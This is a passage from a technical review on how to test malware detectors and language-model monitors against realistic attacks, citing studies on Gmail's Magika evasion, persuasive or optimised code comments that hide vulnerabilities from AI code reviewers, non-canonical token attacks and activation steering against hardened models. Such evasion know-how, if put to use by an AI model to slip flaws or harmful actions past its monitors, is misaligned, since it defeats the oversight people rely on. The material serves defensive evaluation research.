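Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether hardening a classifier on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protects it against realistic attacks. They ran the test in three fields and got a different result in each. The table shows the percentage of realistic attack examples that the classifier still labelled correctly.

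| Task | Not hardened | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one changed single characters to create misspellings. A proofreading tool caught 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.3% of the synonym attacks. Hardening on misspellings gave some protection against synonyms, but less than hardening on synonyms did. Training for up to 20 rounds instead of five did not close the gap. (Anyone can type a misspelling, so in Pierazzi and colleagues' terms these texts fail the test of plausibility, not of whether an attacker could produce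 them.)

The botnet task is to recognise network traffic from hijacked computers. The unrealistic examples came from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack from image research that repeatedly follows the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit. None of them satisfied the known relations between traffic features, such as the link between the number of packets and the number of bytes. Hardening on them still gave complete protection against the realistic attack, on this dataset and on two others where the unhardened classifiers started at 85% and 71%. But the realistic attack was also a feature-space method, though one that satisfies those relations, and the study did not turn its output into real traffic.

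For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, altered program files and ran them in a sandbox to check that they still worked. Hardening on its output raised detection by 19 points. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried hardening on three feature-space attacks, which raised detection by at most 0.6 points. Increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. One of these attacks obeyed every feature constraint the researchers had listed, such as keeping the total number of imported functions consistent with the individual imports. A list of constraints can evidently be correct and still leave out most of what distinguishes a real altered program.

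The researchers explain the pattern by comparing where each attack moves an example. They compared the directions of the realistic and unrealistic attacks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.9 for text, between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic, and only 0.39 for Windows malware. In the botnet task, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The researchers also measured how far each attack moved an example, relative to its distance from the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. AIMED's average was 42.26, compared with about 0.02 for the feature-space attacks.

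This account is sensible, but it rests on a comparison of three fields that the researchers made after seeing the results. The distances also fit it less well than the directions do. On two of the three botnet datasets, the realistic attack moved examples about four times as far as PGD, a difference that Dyrmishi and colleagues treat as small. In the Windows test, the detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees with no gradient, so the researchers ran PGD against a separate neural network. PGD's examples may have failed partly because they targeted a different model, although the two other feature-space attacks did not need gradients and also failed.

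Developers would like unrealistic examples to be enough because they are much faster to generate. For malware, the realistic attack AIMED took 45.3 seconds per example, while the unrealistic attack PGD took 0.002 seconds, making AIMED 22,650 times slower. At those speeds, 1,500 examples take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. In other domains, realistic attacks took only roughly four to five times as long for text and eight times as long for botnet traffic.

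### From hardening to evaluation

Both studies measure whether training on one attack protects against another, whereas an evaluation is meant to estimate how often real attacks would succeed. An attack that is poor for training could still give a good estimate, or the reverse, so the hardening results are only indirect evidence about evaluation.

These results show how a feature-space test can mislead. If a developer retrains SL2013 until the feature-space attack finds no new evasions, and then tests it with the same attack, the detector will look almost perfectly robust. EvadeML may still evade it with 38% of files. Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem rules this out when the feature-space test allows every change that a real file can produce and its search misses no evasions, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. The attack's penalty on changes may have discouraged the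 large edits that EvadeML makes, or its search may have stopped too early.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It tests two attacks on a Windows malware detector that developers update regularly as malware changes. PGD alters the detector's input features, while MalGuise rewrites parts of a real program's control flow (the order in which its instructions run) without changing what the program does. Against the undefended detector, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

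The researchers then hardened the detector against each attack. The best defences cut PGD's success rate to 3.2% and MalGuise's to 5.1%, the latter with little loss of ordinary detection. But detectors hardened against PGD had no added protection from MalGuise, and those hardened against MalGuise remained fully vulnerable to PGD.

The threat from MalGuise stayed about the same after hardening. A tester who used only PGD, which works in feature space, would have greatly overestimated that threat before hardening, when the detector appeared useless, and underestimated it afterwards, when the detector appeared nearly secure.

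The PGD attacker in this study also had the detector's parameters and gradients, while the MalGuise attacker could only submit programs and see their scores. The gap between 100% and 13% therefore reflects both this difference in access and the need to produce a working program. Separating the two effects would require a white-box attack on real programs.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, found closer agreement between feature-space tests and tests on real apps. They hardened an Android detector in feature space, then built real apps from three feature-space attacks. The detector resisted two of the attacks well in both forms. The third, which imitates up to 30 harmless apps and keeps the most successful imitation, remained a problem in both. In feature space, the detector caught 74% of these imitations on one dataset and 54% on the other. But the real apps were translations of the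 same feature-space attacks, so one would expect similar strengths and weaknesses. EvadeML and MalGuise, by contrast, search among real files from the start and can find changes that feature-space attacks don't cover.

Some benchmarks now report the two kinds of robustness separately. ELSA-RAMD, a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors, had one track for feature-space attacks, another for attacks on real apps, and a third for changes in malware over time. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules and their winning entry in *DeepTrust*. In the first two tracks, detectors qualified only if their false positive rate was at most 1%. The organisers then ranked them by the share of malware they still caught after the attacker changed up to 100 features.

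But the difference between a detector's two scores can't be attributed to realizability alone. In the feature-space track, the attacker knew the features and could query the detector without limit, seeing its confidence each time. In the real-app track, the attacker knew neither the model nor its features, and entrants could choose their own features. A detector might do better in the second track only because its attacker knew less.

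DeepTrust beat the next-best competitor by up to 266% in relative terms under feature-space attack and up to 217% under attack on real apps. Its designers hardened it entirely in feature space, but they restricted the changes used in training to those that should leave an app working, mainly additions. This fits Tong and colleagues' finding that feature-space hardening carries over better to real attacks when it preserves what the payload needs to work. It also helps explain the failure in the 2026 Windows study, where PGD could change any input feature within its limit.

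### Gmail's file-type detector

In the studies so far, researchers attacked a detector on its own. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) follows an attack through a system in use. Gmail first checks attachments for signatures of known malware. It then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. One tool it uses to identify types is Magika, a neural network that Google has published. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may never reach the PDF scanner.

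Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The published model had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so the researchers could mount a white-box attack. They first took 1,130 files of 113 types and changed whichever bytes worked best, ignoring the rules of file formats. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases.

Many of those altered files would no longer have opened. The researchers therefore ran a second attack that changed only bytes with no effect on how the file works, such as those in comments and names. They had to change 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with more changes they reached 100%. The second test used just seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word files, so the increase from 5 to 13 bytes isn't an exact measure of how much harder the restriction made the attack. But the restriction clearly did little to stop the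 attack, because most formats allow many harmless edits.

Nasr and colleagues also question the number of changed bytes as a measure of realism. The size of a change to an image matters because a person may look at it, but a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as malicious as one with ten. They still use the count to compare defences, and their results for adversarial training show the danger of assuming that attackers will stay within a byte limit. Models trained to resist changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes did so, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training limit almost always succeeded.

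An attacker who fools Magika must also get the malware past Gmail's other defences. Gmail's other rules blocked some files, and Gmail sent files named as PDFs to its PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. To test the whole system, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, removed its file extension and disguised it from older file-type tools. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled, and it opened normally on a Linux computer.

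That test shows the attack was possible, but one file cannot give a success rate. The 90% figure describes the model, and the rate for the whole system would depend on how many attackers can meet the extra conditions. Removing the extension may also make the recipient less likely to open the file, which the attack requires. The researchers confirmed that the files in this demonstration kept their malicious function but did not check every altered file in the larger tests.

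The result matters for AI monitors that work in stages, such as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where the larger text classifier never checks a prompt that gets past the probe. In Gmail, other rules sometimes corrected Magika's mistakes, so testing Magika alone made the system look weaker than it was. Without such a backup, an attack that gets past the first stage gets past the whole system.

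Google has since changed the model in Gmail so that it scrambles its input with a secret key before classifying it. In tests, an attacker without the key who had trained hundreds of substitute models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

### Checking that altered programs still work

An altered program can fail at several points. It may not reassemble into a valid file, install, or start. It may start and then crash, or run normally without doing the harm the attacker wanted. Checking for each of these in turn catches some failures that the earlier checks miss, but each check takes more work than the one before.

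Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that none had compared the system calls of the original and altered apps. Seven had checked that the apps started, and four of these had also looked for expected messages in a log. The other three had only installed or reassembled the apps. These checks are weak evidence that an app still works, especially for malware, because the harmful code often runs in the background and the app can open and display its menus even after losing the ability to steal anything.

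Many altered apps from two of the earlier attacks failed the stricter checks. The researchers tested 100 apps released by the creators of an attack called ADE. All 100 installed, but of 50 that the researchers ran, only 20 avoided fatal errors and 8 made all the monitored calls that the original app had made. With AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack, 66 of 100 apps installed. Of 50 that the researchers ran, 42 avoided fatal errors and 28 matched the original's calls.

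To account for these failures, Scano and colleagues multiplied the usual success rate, the share of apps that evaded a detector, by the share that still worked. On one dataset, this lowered AdvDroidZero's success rate against DREBIN within 40 queries from 84% to 48%. The rate for their own attack fell less, from 94% to 86%.

Multiplying the two shares assumes that evasive apps break as often as other altered apps. If the most heavily altered apps are both the most evasive and the most likely to break, the true rate is lower. The adjusted figures for AdvDroidZero may also be too high because they seem to leave out apps that failed to install. Only 66% of apps passed the installation test, yet 84% of the 50 apps ran without errors, which suggests that the 50 came only from apps that had already installed. A tester can avoid both problems by checking function and evasion on the same apps and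 counting only those that pass both.

The failures counted in a functionality test can also include some that the attack did not cause. In the PAD study, Li, Cui and colleagues used a tool that taps and swipes at random, and treated an app as intact if the original and altered versions went through the same activities. They rechecked failures by hand. Under the most damaging attack on each dataset, 65 of 89 installable apps (73%) kept their function on the first dataset and 58 of 84 (69%) on the second. But unaltered apps passed the same test in only 80 of 89 cases (90%) and 76 of 86 cases (88%). The attacks therefore account for a loss of roughly 17 to 19 percentage points, and the remaining failures would have occurred anyway.

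Some attacks failed because Android's checks rejected the code they had inserted. Others failed because the app detected that the names of system functions had changed and stopped with an error. A more careful attacker could probably fix the first problem, as Scano and colleagues did for the 2019 attack.

Other failures come from the test environment. Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects an emulator (a simulated phone), and some apps lack the code they need to run on one. Scano and colleagues used a physical phone for these reasons. Tong and colleagues had a similar problem with PDFs. For one of their tests, they started with 500 ready-made attack files but used only the 376 in which their sandbox detected malicious behaviour. The other 124 may have been broken or may have needed a different version of the PDF reader.

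Running the unaltered originals through the same procedure helps separate these explanations. A similar control is useful when measuring detection, because handling a file can change its score even when the attack does nothing. Android requires anyone who modifies an app to sign it again with a digital certificate. When Scano and colleagues submitted original malicious apps to about 70 commercial antivirus engines, an average of 27% of the engines flagged each app. Re-signing the apps without changing their code lowered this to 22%, and the full attack lowered it to 13%. About a third of the attack's apparent effect therefore came from the new signature.

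## How do these constraints apply to text, code and agent actions?

A language-model monitor computes its score in several steps. An attacker produces an object, such as a chat message, a program or a web page. Software around the model extracts text from the object and adds the system's own instructions and markers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The model looks up an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, for each token, then computes its activations from the embeddings, layer by layer. Testers can change the object, text, tokens, embeddings or activations directly, but the result may be something that the previous step could never produce.

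### Five levels of attack

Editing activations gives a tester the most freedom, but there may be no sequence of embeddings that makes the model compute the edited activations. Editing embeddings is more restrictive, but an edited embedding will almost never match a real token, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens supplies only 100,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing jailbreaks, includes attacks on embeddings, attacks on tokens, and a hybrid that searches continuous values but repeatedly returns to real tokens.

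A token sequence is possible as text only if the tokenizer would produce it from something a person could type. The text must also come from a real object, such as the program, web page or agent session that the monitor reads about. A program must still compile and keep its flaw. For a web page that an agent visits, the attacker must be able to publish the page, and the agent's browser must pass on the relevant text. A session record must describe a session that could have happened. A tester who edits the record directly could show a command returning a result that it never returns, much like the malware features that described an app of zero bytes.

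If a tester could search each level completely, the miss rates under attack would be ordered like this:

$$M_{\text{object}}\le M_{\text{text}}\le M_{\text{token}}\le M_{\text{embedding}}\le M_{\text{activation}}$$

The reasoning and the main assumption are the same as in the first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues. The assumption is that the test at each level allows everything that valid attacks at the level to its left can produce. A limit on the size of changes can make this assumption false. If a tester allows only small changes to embeddings, replacing a single word may exceed the limit, and the embedding test could then produce a lower miss rate than a test on text.

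### Token sequences that no text produces

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give a simple test for whether a token sequence can come from text. Let $\tau$ turn text into tokens and $\kappa$ turn tokens back into text. A token sequence *u* is canonical if it survives a round trip:

$$\tau(\kappa(u))=u$$

GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for "th" and another for "e", which together decode to "the". But the tokenizer encodes "the" as one token, so the two-token sequence fails the test because it changes when decoded and re-encoded. The tokens "th" and "x" pass, because the tokenizer has no single token for "thx". If an attack depends on "th" and "e" staying separate, nobody can carry it out by typing, because the monitor would receive the single token for "the" instead.

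Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of token sequences that encode "Hello, world", only one of them canonical, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that byte-pair encoding, the method most language models use, always gives the same tokens for the same text. Someone who submits text therefore can't choose which of these sequences the model receives.

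Some attacks deliberately use the other encodings. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a search over ways of splitting the same string into tokens until a model's behaviour changes. The text and its meaning stay the same. But the attacker must be able to submit tokens directly, as people can when they run an open-weight model on their own computers, so these attacks matter little for monitors on hosted systems. People running their own model could usually switch off any monitor too.

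Testers can also make this mistake by accident. Many automated attacks add a string to the end of a request and check only whether that string survives conversion from tokens to text and back. But its first letters may merge with the last letters of the request, or its last letters with the markers that follow. These merges are small side-effect features, since they change tokens that the attack was not meant to change. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 runs of one attack, which produced 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than earlier filters. The problem affected 94% of runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the earlier filters were impossible to type.

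Against Llama 2, this stricter check and other fixes to tokenization together raised the attack success rate by up to 28%. Presumably the attack had been trying prompts that could not work as text and optimising against slightly wrong inputs. A test at the wrong level can therefore understate the danger as well as overstate it. The safest procedure is to turn every successful attack into text, send it through the same interface that real users have, and let each model apply its own tokenizer, because the monitor and the model it protects may split the same text differently.

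### The four malware constraints for a monitor

Each of the four constraints on altered malware corresponds to a question about the system around the monitor. The table lists typical answers for three settings.

| Malware constraint | Question for a monitor test | Chat request | Code under review | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which part of the input does the attacker write? | The user's messages, but not the system's instructions or markers | Code, comments and descriptions of changes | The agent's commands and reasoning, but not the true output of its tools |
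| Preserved semantics | What payload must survive? | A useful answer to the harmful request | A flaw that someone can still exploit | A harmful action that takes effect |
| Plausibility | Who or what would notice an odd input? | Often only the monitor | Human reviewers and style checkers | People who read the sessions or use the results |
| Robustness to preprocessing | What happens before the monitor reads the input? | Tokenization, length limits and character filters | Removal of comments, splitting of large files | Shortening or summarising of long sessions |

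The answers depend on who is attacking. In the last column, the attacker is the agent itself. If the attacker is instead an outsider who plants instructions on a web page, they can write only to that page, and the payload is whatever the agent does as a result. A test that lets this outsider rewrite the agent's reasoning gives them too much control.

### Constraints on adversarial text

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints on attacks against text classifiers into four groups and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

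*Semantics* requires the altered text to keep its meaning, so "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" cannot have "summer's" changed to "winter's". *Grammaticality* forbids new errors, such as "compares thee". *Overlap* limits how many characters may change, so it rules out a line full of misspellings. *Non-suspicion* requires the text to look unmodified, so it rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", which keeps the meaning but mixes the English of two periods.

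Morris and colleagues then checked whether two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, met the constraints they were meant to follow. Both replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. The researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. The classifier's label went from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack even though the new label was arguably right.

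A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by GeneticAttack. People shown a mix of original sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then tightened TextFooler's constraints by adding the grammar checker and raising two thresholds, one for how similar a replacement word must be to the original and one for how similar the whole sentence must be. They chose the thresholds by asking people to judge examples. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4, and people's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. Across five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

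The meaning thresholds caused most of that fall. On short film reviews, the tightened attack succeeded 10.6% of the time. Removing only the grammar check raised this to 11.6%, only the sentence threshold to 28.7%, and only the word threshold to 52.9%. Looser constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

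The true miss rate against text that keeps its meaning could be higher than 10.6%, because a similarity threshold strict enough to exclude most bad substitutions will also exclude some good ones, and replacing words one at a time is only one way to rephrase a sentence. Morris and colleagues leave open how well the classifiers would withstand careful paraphrases.

The four constraints also fit some monitors poorly. In review classification, an altered review must keep its whole meaning, because otherwise the correct label might change. Someone trying to get a harmful answer past a monitor can change the tone, setting or language of the request, as long as the answer is still useful. Grammatical errors matter if something in the system checks grammar, as when an altered essay must fool both a plagiarism detector and a teacher. Morris and colleagues themselves say that different uses call for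 different constraints.

### Code review as a worked case

Code is more constrained than ordinary text but less constrained than malware. Language models now review code for security flaws before a project accepts it, which makes them monitors in the sense used here. Evaluators can test a program's behaviour, but the compiler or interpreter ignores comments, so an attacker can write almost anything in them without breaking the payload.

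*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) measured how much that freedom helps an attacker. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and confirmed the flaws with conventional analysis tools. Each program had several versions that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, and another had comments written to persuade a reviewer that the code was safe. Eight language models reviewed both. The comments had to look plausible to human developers, and Thornton wrote them in advance instead of adjusting them to each model.

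The persuasive comments made no statistically significant difference for any model. Commercial models detected 89–96% of the flaws without comments and 92–94% with them. Three open-weight models detected 53–72% without comments and 58–72% with them. Three kinds of more elaborate comments seemed at first to raise detection, but Thornton had tried them only on the first 30 programs, which turned out to be easier.

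However, an average can hide how the comments affect individual flaws. Thornton's test compares the number of flaws that a model missed only with the comments to the number it missed only without them. If the two numbers are similar, the average hardly changes, even if both are large. The miss rate under attack counts a flaw as missed if the model misses it in either version. Thornton's counts are detailed enough to calculate this rate for the five models that reviewed all 100 programs with and without the comments.

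| Model | Missed without comments | Missed with persuasive comments | Missed in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 29 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30 | 28 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 47 | 42 | 59 |

For the three open-weight models, an attacker who could try both versions would get 10 to 12 more flaws through than one who submitted only the plain code. Some of this gain may be random, since each model reviewed each version once and its answers can vary between runs. Reviewing the plain code twice would show how much. The averages are the right measure for Thornton's attacker, who doesn't know which model will review the code and gets no feedback, but not for one who can resubmit rejected code.

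The scoring may also hide some of the harm the comments do to detection. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the model's answer contained a keyword for it. A persuasive comment can contain that keyword while denying the flaw, so a model that just repeated the comment would get credit. An audit found this in 1 of 14 answers to the more elaborate comments. Uncommented code has no comment to repeat, so this error would not cancel out, despite Thornton's argument that scoring errors cancel because both versions use the same keywords. Thornton also did not measure false positives.

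### When an algorithm writes the comments

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, got a very different result. They used 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions and five kinds of edit meant to preserve the program's behaviour, including changes to comments and variable names. They used an algorithm to optimise the inserted text against one open-weight model, then used the same text on other models.

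With comments alone, the attack hid 92% of the flaws that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had detected, 65% of GPT-4o's, 18% of GPT-5-mini's and 4% of StarCoder2-15B's. Text optimised by the search succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 13% for random text of the same length under the same conditions.

The two studies used different models, programs and prompts, so the contrast between their results has more than one possible cause. Both let the attacker write comments freely, but they differ in two ways that affect realism. Sun and colleagues searched for text that works, while Thornton wrote comments by hand and required that a human developer would accept them. Sun and colleagues' optimised strings often look unnatural. They acknowledge that a style checker or a project's naming rules might catch these strings, and that their success rates assume no such check. Thornton's rule is more realistic for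 a project where a person reads every change, but an automatic gate with no human reader would not stop a string for looking strange.

With all five edits allowed, the share of flaws that GPT-4o missed rose from 54% to 94%. GPT-5-mini's miss rate rose from 26% to 59%, which makes it the most robust of the six models against these attacks. But it also flagged 54% of harmless functions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues doubt that it would be usable as a gate on its own, and part of its robustness may come from flagging code more often, whether or not it is flawed.

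### Testing whether the flaw survives

Sun and colleagues checked their edits with a parser, which analyses the structure of code without running it, and found no new errors in about 99.5% of the altered functions it examined. They also tried to compile 1,434 functions that were complete enough to compile alone. Every version with altered comments compiled, but 131 of the versions with renamed variables did not, mostly because the new name clashed with one the system already used. They counted these as failed attacks.

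Compiling is nearly enough to show that a change to comments preserves the code's behavior, because the compiler discards comments before it translates the code. It is weaker evidence for the other edits, because altered code can compile and still behave differently. Sun and colleagues could not run the functions, which came without the programs they belonged to.

A later evaluation, *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), does run the code. AI agents planted memory errors in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries, and each agent had to supply an input that triggered its error. An attack was valid only if this input crashed the altered library but not the original. A reviewing agent then examined the change without seeing the input and could repair the code. Afterwards the researchers ran the input again, and the attack counted as successful if the library still crashed, whatever the reviewer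 had reported.

About a quarter of the attempts did not produce a valid attack, because the agent refused or its planted error did not work. Of the 1,088 valid attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 85%, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped 88% and GPT-6-Sol stopped 91%. 28 attacks, or 2.6%, got past all three.

Running the code shows whether the flaw survived, but evaluators still have to decide what counts as catching it. In 79 of GPT-6-Sol's 100 misses, it edited the wrong part of the code, usually after rejecting the change. Yang and colleagues count these as misses because the flaw was still there. If a project discarded every rejected change, most of these misses would become catches, and GPT-6-Sol's miss rate could fall from 9% to about 2%. But in about nine in ten of these cases, its report never mentioned the planted code, so how much credit it would deserve depends on how often it also rejects honest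 changes.

Detection also depends on how much surrounding code the monitor sees. Sonnet 5 caught 90% of 143 attacks when it saw only the edited changes and those that depended on them, but 80% when it saw the project's full recent history. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* tested this on a larger scale, with 18,400 calls to models checking scripts for malicious code, and varied the file size and the number and position of misleading comments. SecurityBrief reports that detection was close to 100% for files under 500 kilobytes and only 12–18% for those over three megabytes, a stronger effect than any wording had. Files that large can exceed some models' input limits, so part of the drop may come from text the model never read. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, so a reviewer that resists persuasive comments in them may still miss a flaw in a large project.

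### Comments that never reach the monitor

A defender can also remove the attacker's free text. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a vulnerability detector that first extracts the code along relevant execution paths and ignores comments, so no comment can affect its verdict. When Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor directives from C code, three of their five attacks stopped working entirely. The other two, which rename variables and add code that never runs, were unaffected.

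It is less clear how much this defence harms the monitor's accuracy. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when a filter removed misleading comments. But the model had also scored 89% on the plain code, and the four-point difference was not statistically significant in Thornton's own analysis, so it is weak evidence that the comments had been helping. In Sun and colleagues' study, filtering unaltered code raised the number of flaws that Llama 3.1 8B detected by 8.6% and its false positive rate by about one percentage point. For GPT-4o, filtering cut the false positive rate from 36% to 30%. The filter changes the monitor's ordinary behaviour in either case, so testers need to run the attack and measure false positives with the same filter that the deployed system uses.

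### How far the comparison with malware goes

One wrong byte can stop a program from running, which limits how malware authors can change their code. Chat users mostly avoid this constraint because a language model will usually respond to misspelled, repetitive or half-meaningless text. *AdversariaLLM* notes that realistic attackers can type almost anything, which is why limits on the size of a change, borrowed from image research, are of little use for text.

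As with malware, plausibility limits an attacker only if something checks for it. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind. A chat user who disguises a harmful request is in a similar position, because the same person writes the odd text and wants the answer. Sometimes the monitor itself checks for plausibility. One model in the Cloudflare study treated large numbers of repeated comments as a sign of abuse, and its detection rate reached 91% when a script contained 1,000 of them. A tester does not need a separate plausibility rule for such a model, because running the attack against it already tests plausibility.

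Payloads are also harder to verify in text than in code. Tests of a program's behaviour are never complete, but each one has a definite result, such as whether a library crashes on a given input. In text, it is a matter of degree whether a paraphrased request still asks for the same thing, or whether an answer is detailed enough to be dangerous, and judges, whether human or automatic, disagree. Even preserving the meaning perfectly may not be the right test. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

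Agents' actions are closer to malware in this respect. If the payload is a deleted file, a money transfer or a flaw in a library, a tester can run the whole session in an isolated copy of the system and check the result. Testers can therefore use *CyberDual*'s approach for many agent monitors, but not for harms that consist of what the agent says.

The comparison holds best where the monitor and its target read the same input differently. Let $\varphi_M(x')$ be what the monitor reads from an altered item and $\varphi_T(x')$ what the target reads, whether the target is a compiler, a computer or another language model. An attack must satisfy two conditions at once:

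$$s(\varphi_M(x'))<t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi_T(x')\ \text{keeps the payload}$$

The easiest changes to exploit affect how the monitor processes an input but not how the target does. In code review, for example, comments can influence the monitor without changing what the code does. Attackers can also exploit a length limit on the monitor if the target processes the whole text, as happened with Gmail's file-type detector. An activation probe leaves less room for such differences because it uses numbers that the target model computes while producing its answer.

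## What do attacks on internal activations show about inputs someone could write?

Someone trying to fool an activation probe can change the model's activations only by writing text. But researchers often test models and monitors by changing embeddings or activations directly, because this makes it easier to search for attacks and the result might give an upper bound on how well any text attack could do.

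### Why the search is easier

An attacker can only change text by whole tokens, but embeddings and activations are continuous, so an algorithm can follow the gradient towards a damaging change. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives a second reason why activations are easier to attack than text. A model's inner layers hold more compressed and abstract representations than its input, so an attacker can trigger a failure there without first finding the text that would cause it.

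Attacking embeddings can take much less time than attacking text. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six text attacks on each of 300 harmful prompts, which took 1,731 seconds per prompt on average. An embedding attack took about five seconds.

### When the result is a bound

A test on activations that finds no evasion rules out text attacks only if the search was complete and covered every change in activations that text can produce. These are the conditions of Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem.

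A complete search is easy for a linear probe, which computes its score from the activations *h* as $s(h)=w\cdot h+b$. If the tester allows any change $\delta$ of length up to $\varepsilon$, the worst one points directly against the weights *w*, so the lowest possible score is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} s(h+\delta)=s(h)-\varepsilon\|w\|$$

Allowing every change that text can produce is harder. The calculation covers a rewritten request only if its activations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original's. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the test may leave out the rewordings that matter. If it is large, the lowest score falls below the threshold for every item, and the test gives no useful upper bound on the miss rate.

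Adversarial training experiments suggest that limiting attacks to small embedding changes leaves out important paraphrases. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) reported that training a model to withstand such changes also protected it against text attacks. *MixAT* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way against a wider range of text attacks, and at least one attack worked for 70% of harmful requests. Paraphrasing alone worked for 40%. Training on paraphrases without embedding changes left the overall success rate at 77.5%, but applying embedding changes to both the paraphrases and the original requests cut it to 15%. This evidence is limited because the models refuse requests instead of monitoring them, and the original embedding training may have left the model vulnerable even to changes within the limit.

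### Activations that no prompt produces

Conversely, a test can succeed with activations that no text produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering normally results in such activations. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to stop it refusing requests.

If a model starts from random parameters and trains for a finite number of steps, the probability that any prompt exactly reproduces a given steered state is zero. Each prompt produces one set of activations in a continuous space, and the squared distance between those activations and the steered state is a smooth (specifically, real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with probability zero, and Mishra and colleagues show that this distance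 is not zero everywhere. Each prompt therefore has zero probability of matching the steered state, and because the model accepts a finite number of prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

An attacker doesn't need an exact match, though, because a probe gives nearly the same score to nearly the same activations. The theorem would hold even if some prompt's activations came within a millionth of the steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. In their experiments on three small models, they chose the token at each position whose activations were closest to the steered ones. This search usually returned the original prompt, and the activations it found were still far from the steered ones. But it considered only prompts of the original length.

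Another test used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of a model answering harmful questions. Prompts with 32 or more examples often overcame the model's refusals, but the activations moved further from the steered ones. Text can therefore achieve the same result as steering while producing different activations, so a failure to reproduce steered activations with text is not evidence that text attacks will fail.

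In one of their comparisons, much of the apparent gap between text attacks and steering may come from the weakness of the text attack. A Llama 3 model hardened against changes to its activations complied with none of 572 harmful requests under a simple text attack, but with 91% under steering. The 0% is only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability to text attacks, because it comes from one weak attack. In *MixAT*'s tests, a Llama 3 model hardened by the same general method gave in to at least one of several text attacks on 40% of requests. The two studies used different requests and success tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

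### Tampering as a conservative estimate

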